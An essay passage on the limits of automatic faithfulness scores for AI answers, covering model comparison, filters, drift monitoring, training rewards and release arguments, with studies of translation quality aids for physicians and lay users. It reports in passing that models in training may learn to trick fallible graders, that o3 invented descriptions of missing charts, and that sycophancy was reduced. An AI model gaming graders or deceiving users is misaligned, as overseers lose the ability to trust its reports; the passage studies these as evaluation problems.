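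OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the same claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the card doesn't give the sample's composition. If about 90% of the claims were correct, a grader that approved everything would have done better. But the sample may have contained extra suspected errors, which would make 75% more respectable. OpenAI's staff also read the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is plausible, since automatic translation metrics have also agreed with professionals better than less expert raters did. But reading only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. The card also doesn't give a separate agreement rate for each model, which a comparison between models needs most.

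The difference between GPT-5 and o3 is so large that grader error could have produced it only if the error differed greatly between the two models. This kind of evidence is too weak to establish smaller differences.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different test. Its prompts come from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The card reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, and Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also favour the new model. If many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol or a close relative, the prompts were selected for that model's failures and not for Astra's. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. The card's short section on hallucinations doesn't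 report how often the grader agreed with people.

Differences in how often models decline to answer complicate comparisons further. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the lowest error rate of those compared on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, at 12.1%, but answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. A September 2026 system card from Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Which version is safer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which scores can't determine.

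Scores also need to be corrected for length. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on one of its health tests, because long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. This lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. Faithfulness scores tend to have the opposite bias, favouring short answers.

Comparison is among the easiest of the five uses to justify. For example, Godbole and Jia's two best judges never scored a significantly worse system significantly higher. A faithfulness score can therefore support a choice between versions when the gap in scores is large and the answers are similar in length and style.

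### Blocking or flagging single answers

A filter does harm when it passes a serious mistake. False alarms also do harm, because people who see many of them stop paying attention. A hospital needs to know how often the filter catches dangerous errors in this system's answers, and what readers do when they see the filter's results.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues studied the second of these questions in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023). They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and nine of them at least moderately risky for a patient. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

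All 65 physicians first decided without help. For a second round, 30 of them saw a label based on the quality estimation metric COMET-QE, which rated how much of the meaning the translation preserved. The other 35 saw a backtranslation of the Chinese into English by Google Translate. Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions by adding a physician's confidence when the decision was right and subtracting it when it was wrong, for a maximum of 100.

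The quality labels raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6, while the backtranslations hardly changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. But the physicians with backtranslations were much better at withholding dangerous translations. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, 94% of them correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

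The labels were part of the reason. COMET-QE gave its lowest label to only two of the nine risky translations, including the one that the bilingual physicians had called life-threatening. It gave five the middle label and two the top label. The cut-offs came from 125 sentences that a single physician had labelled, and the middle label covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1.

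Physicians given quality labels were also more confident about using the tool at work, averaging 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those given backtranslations. A hospital that chose between the two aids by overall accuracy or staff preference would have picked the quality labels, which let more dangerous sentences through. The study deliberately included many error-prone sentences. In an earlier study, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese discharge sentences and 2% of Spanish ones. At such rates, the good sentences would dominate any overall score even more.

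The study covers one language pair and only 28 sentences. The sentence-level figures compare the two aids with each other, so they don't show whether the labels made physicians less careful than they would have been without help.

A follow-up with lay users tested more kinds of help. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish whether they would share translated COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe to share. Each participant decided first alone and then with one of four aids:

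| Aid | Correct decisions with it | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors, from XCOMET-XXL | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The two aids that assessed the translation directly did worse than the two that let people compare meanings themselves. Participants rated the explanations as helpful as the better aids, even though explanations most often led them to abandon a correct decision. Even with the best aid, nearly a quarter of decisions were wrong, and most groups were worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. The errors were artificial, so real ones may be easier or harder to notice.

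The table came from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). A language model writes questions about the source, then answers each one twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation. Different answers suggest an error. Because the questions come from the source, the method can detect omissions, which a check of the output's own claims can't. Its scores also reflected severity. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.815 for translations with artificial spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those with altered meanings. On real errors in biomedical translations, simulated decisions to accept or reject were more accurate with AskQE than with other quality estimation metrics.

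The nearest equivalent for a faithfulness filter is to show the reader the source passage beside each claim. Some products offer part of this. IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric*, a documentation page for its AI monitoring software, describes a score from 0 to 1 that, with some models, comes with the source sentences that contributed most to the output. The page lists threshold limits of 0 and 1, the whole range of the score, and recommends no value in between, so customers have to find a cut-off themselves. Even a default shared by two tools is little help, because Vectara's leaderboard applies 0.5 to a classifier's output and DeepEval applies it to a share of claims. Given Moghe and colleagues' results, there is also little reason to expect a cut-off from one task to work on another.

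It is also hard to show that a filter catches dangerous errors. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them, a developer has to see it catch about 60 in a row. If one answer in 5,000 contains such an error, people would have to check about 300,000 answers to find 60. In practice the developer has to plant errors, such as changed doses or dropped negations, and accept that real ones may be subtler.

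Current scores can justify using a filter as an additional check, especially to choose which answers a person reads first. I know of no published test of a faithfulness judge that would justify relying on one alone to protect against a wrong dose.

### Watching for drift

Once a system is in use, a developer can score its answers every day and investigate when the average changes. This can work even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because only a change in the average matters. The harmful error is a decline in faithfulness that leaves the average score unchanged.

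Take the judge from the earlier example, which flags 80% of unfaithful answers and passes 95% of faithful ones. The table shows what it would report after three different changes:

| What changes | Unfaithful answers | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 6.5% |
| The model makes twice as many errors of the same kinds | 4% | 8.0% |
| New documents confuse the judge, which now passes only 93.5% of faithful answers | 2% | 8.0% |
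| The model starts making errors that the judge can't tell from faithful answers | 4% | 6.5% |

With 10,000 answers a week, a rise from 6.5% to 8.0% is far too large to be chance. The developer would know that something had changed, but couldn't tell from the score whether it was the model or the documents. In the last row, the number of errors has doubled, but there is no alarm.

The judge may change too. A company can update a proprietary model without notice, as Kocmi and Federmann warned about their translation judge. OpenAI says its graders, policies and test sets change over time, so scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. A developer can detect a changed judge by rescoring the same stored answers at regular intervals, since any change in their scores comes from the judge.

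That leaves changes in the documents and errors the judge can't detect. People have to check for these by regularly reading a small random sample of new answers, including ones the judge passed. With that sample, today's scores are good enough for this purpose. A false alarm takes some reading time, and a true one can reveal a fault, such as a broken search index, that reviewers might otherwise take weeks to notice.

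### Rewarding a model in training

When developers use faithfulness scores in training, the harm comes from errors that the judge misses and from shorter or vaguer answers. Developers therefore need human ratings of the trained model, with separate measures of coverage and serious errors. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 lacked such ratings.

The GPT-5 system card describes a better sequence for another fault, sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It then estimated from real conversations that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. Measuring real conversations guards against gains that exist only on test prompts. But if a similar grader does the measuring, it can miss the same faults as the first, and the card warns that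 models in training may learn to "trick" fallible graders.

A developer should also avoid using the reward judge for anything else. Suppose three checks, a training reward, a filter and a monitor, each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of errors get past all three, but if all three use the same judge, 20% do, and training may have made those errors more common.

With these precautions, a faithfulness reward is a reasonable way to improve a model, but the reward score is poor evidence that the model has improved.

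### Arguing that a system is safe enough to release

An argument for releasing a system has to show that serious harm will stay below some limit in the setting where people will use it. The harmful mistake here is overconfidence, such as taking a 99% faithfulness score as proof that dangerous answers are rare. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, experts would have to read 30,000 answers and find no dangerous errors. At five minutes per answer, that would take 2,500 hours, and the developer would have to repeat the work after any major change.

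Developers can supplement this with tests in which the right behaviour is known in advance. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, so that any description of a chart had to be invented. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 9% of the responses from GPT-5's thinking version. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes separate tests for hallucinated inputs, factual errors and false premises. Cases like these are easy for a judge, which doesn't have to search a long source for support. But a model that admits an image is missing may still misread a table it has been given.

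Agreement among several automatic evaluators adds less evidence than it seems to. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, objects that the evaluators in that card came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods allow, not that the model is unsafe. OpenAI similarly concedes that seeing no failures in its alignment tests for Astra "does not establish reliability across settings".

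The argument for using imperfect scores is that they help staff find errors among more answers than they can read. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day, 2% of them unfaithful, and its staff can read 500. If they read 500 at random, they would find about 10 errors. If they read 500 of the answers flagged by the judge in the earlier example, they would find about 123. No hospital or company could hire enough people to read every answer, so without an automatic check, answers would often not be checked at all.

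The opposing worry is that a good score leads people to stop checking. OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. The same could happen with a judge. If a clinician who reads every summary catches a share h of the errors without a judge, and a share k of the remaining errors once a judge with sensitivity s has removed the ones it can find, the judge reduces the number of errors that reach patients only if

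(1 − s)(1 − k) < 1 − h

A judge can reduce the share of errors that reach patients overall while letting through more of the most serious errors. Suppose the clinician used to catch 70% of errors of every kind and, reassured by the judge, now catches only 20% of those the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of all errors, the share reaching patients falls from 30% to 16%. But if it catches only 40% of wrong doses, the share of wrong doses reaching patients rises from 30% to 48%.

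Both sides of this dispute make claims about s, h and k, which a hospital can measure before release. It can plant known errors of different severity in summaries, have some clinicians read them with the judge's verdict and others without it, and count the errors each group catches. Mehandru and colleagues' experiment used a similar design. A release argument that relies on both a faithfulness score and a human reader needs such a trial, because neither the judge's accuracy nor the reader's alone shows how many errors will get past both.
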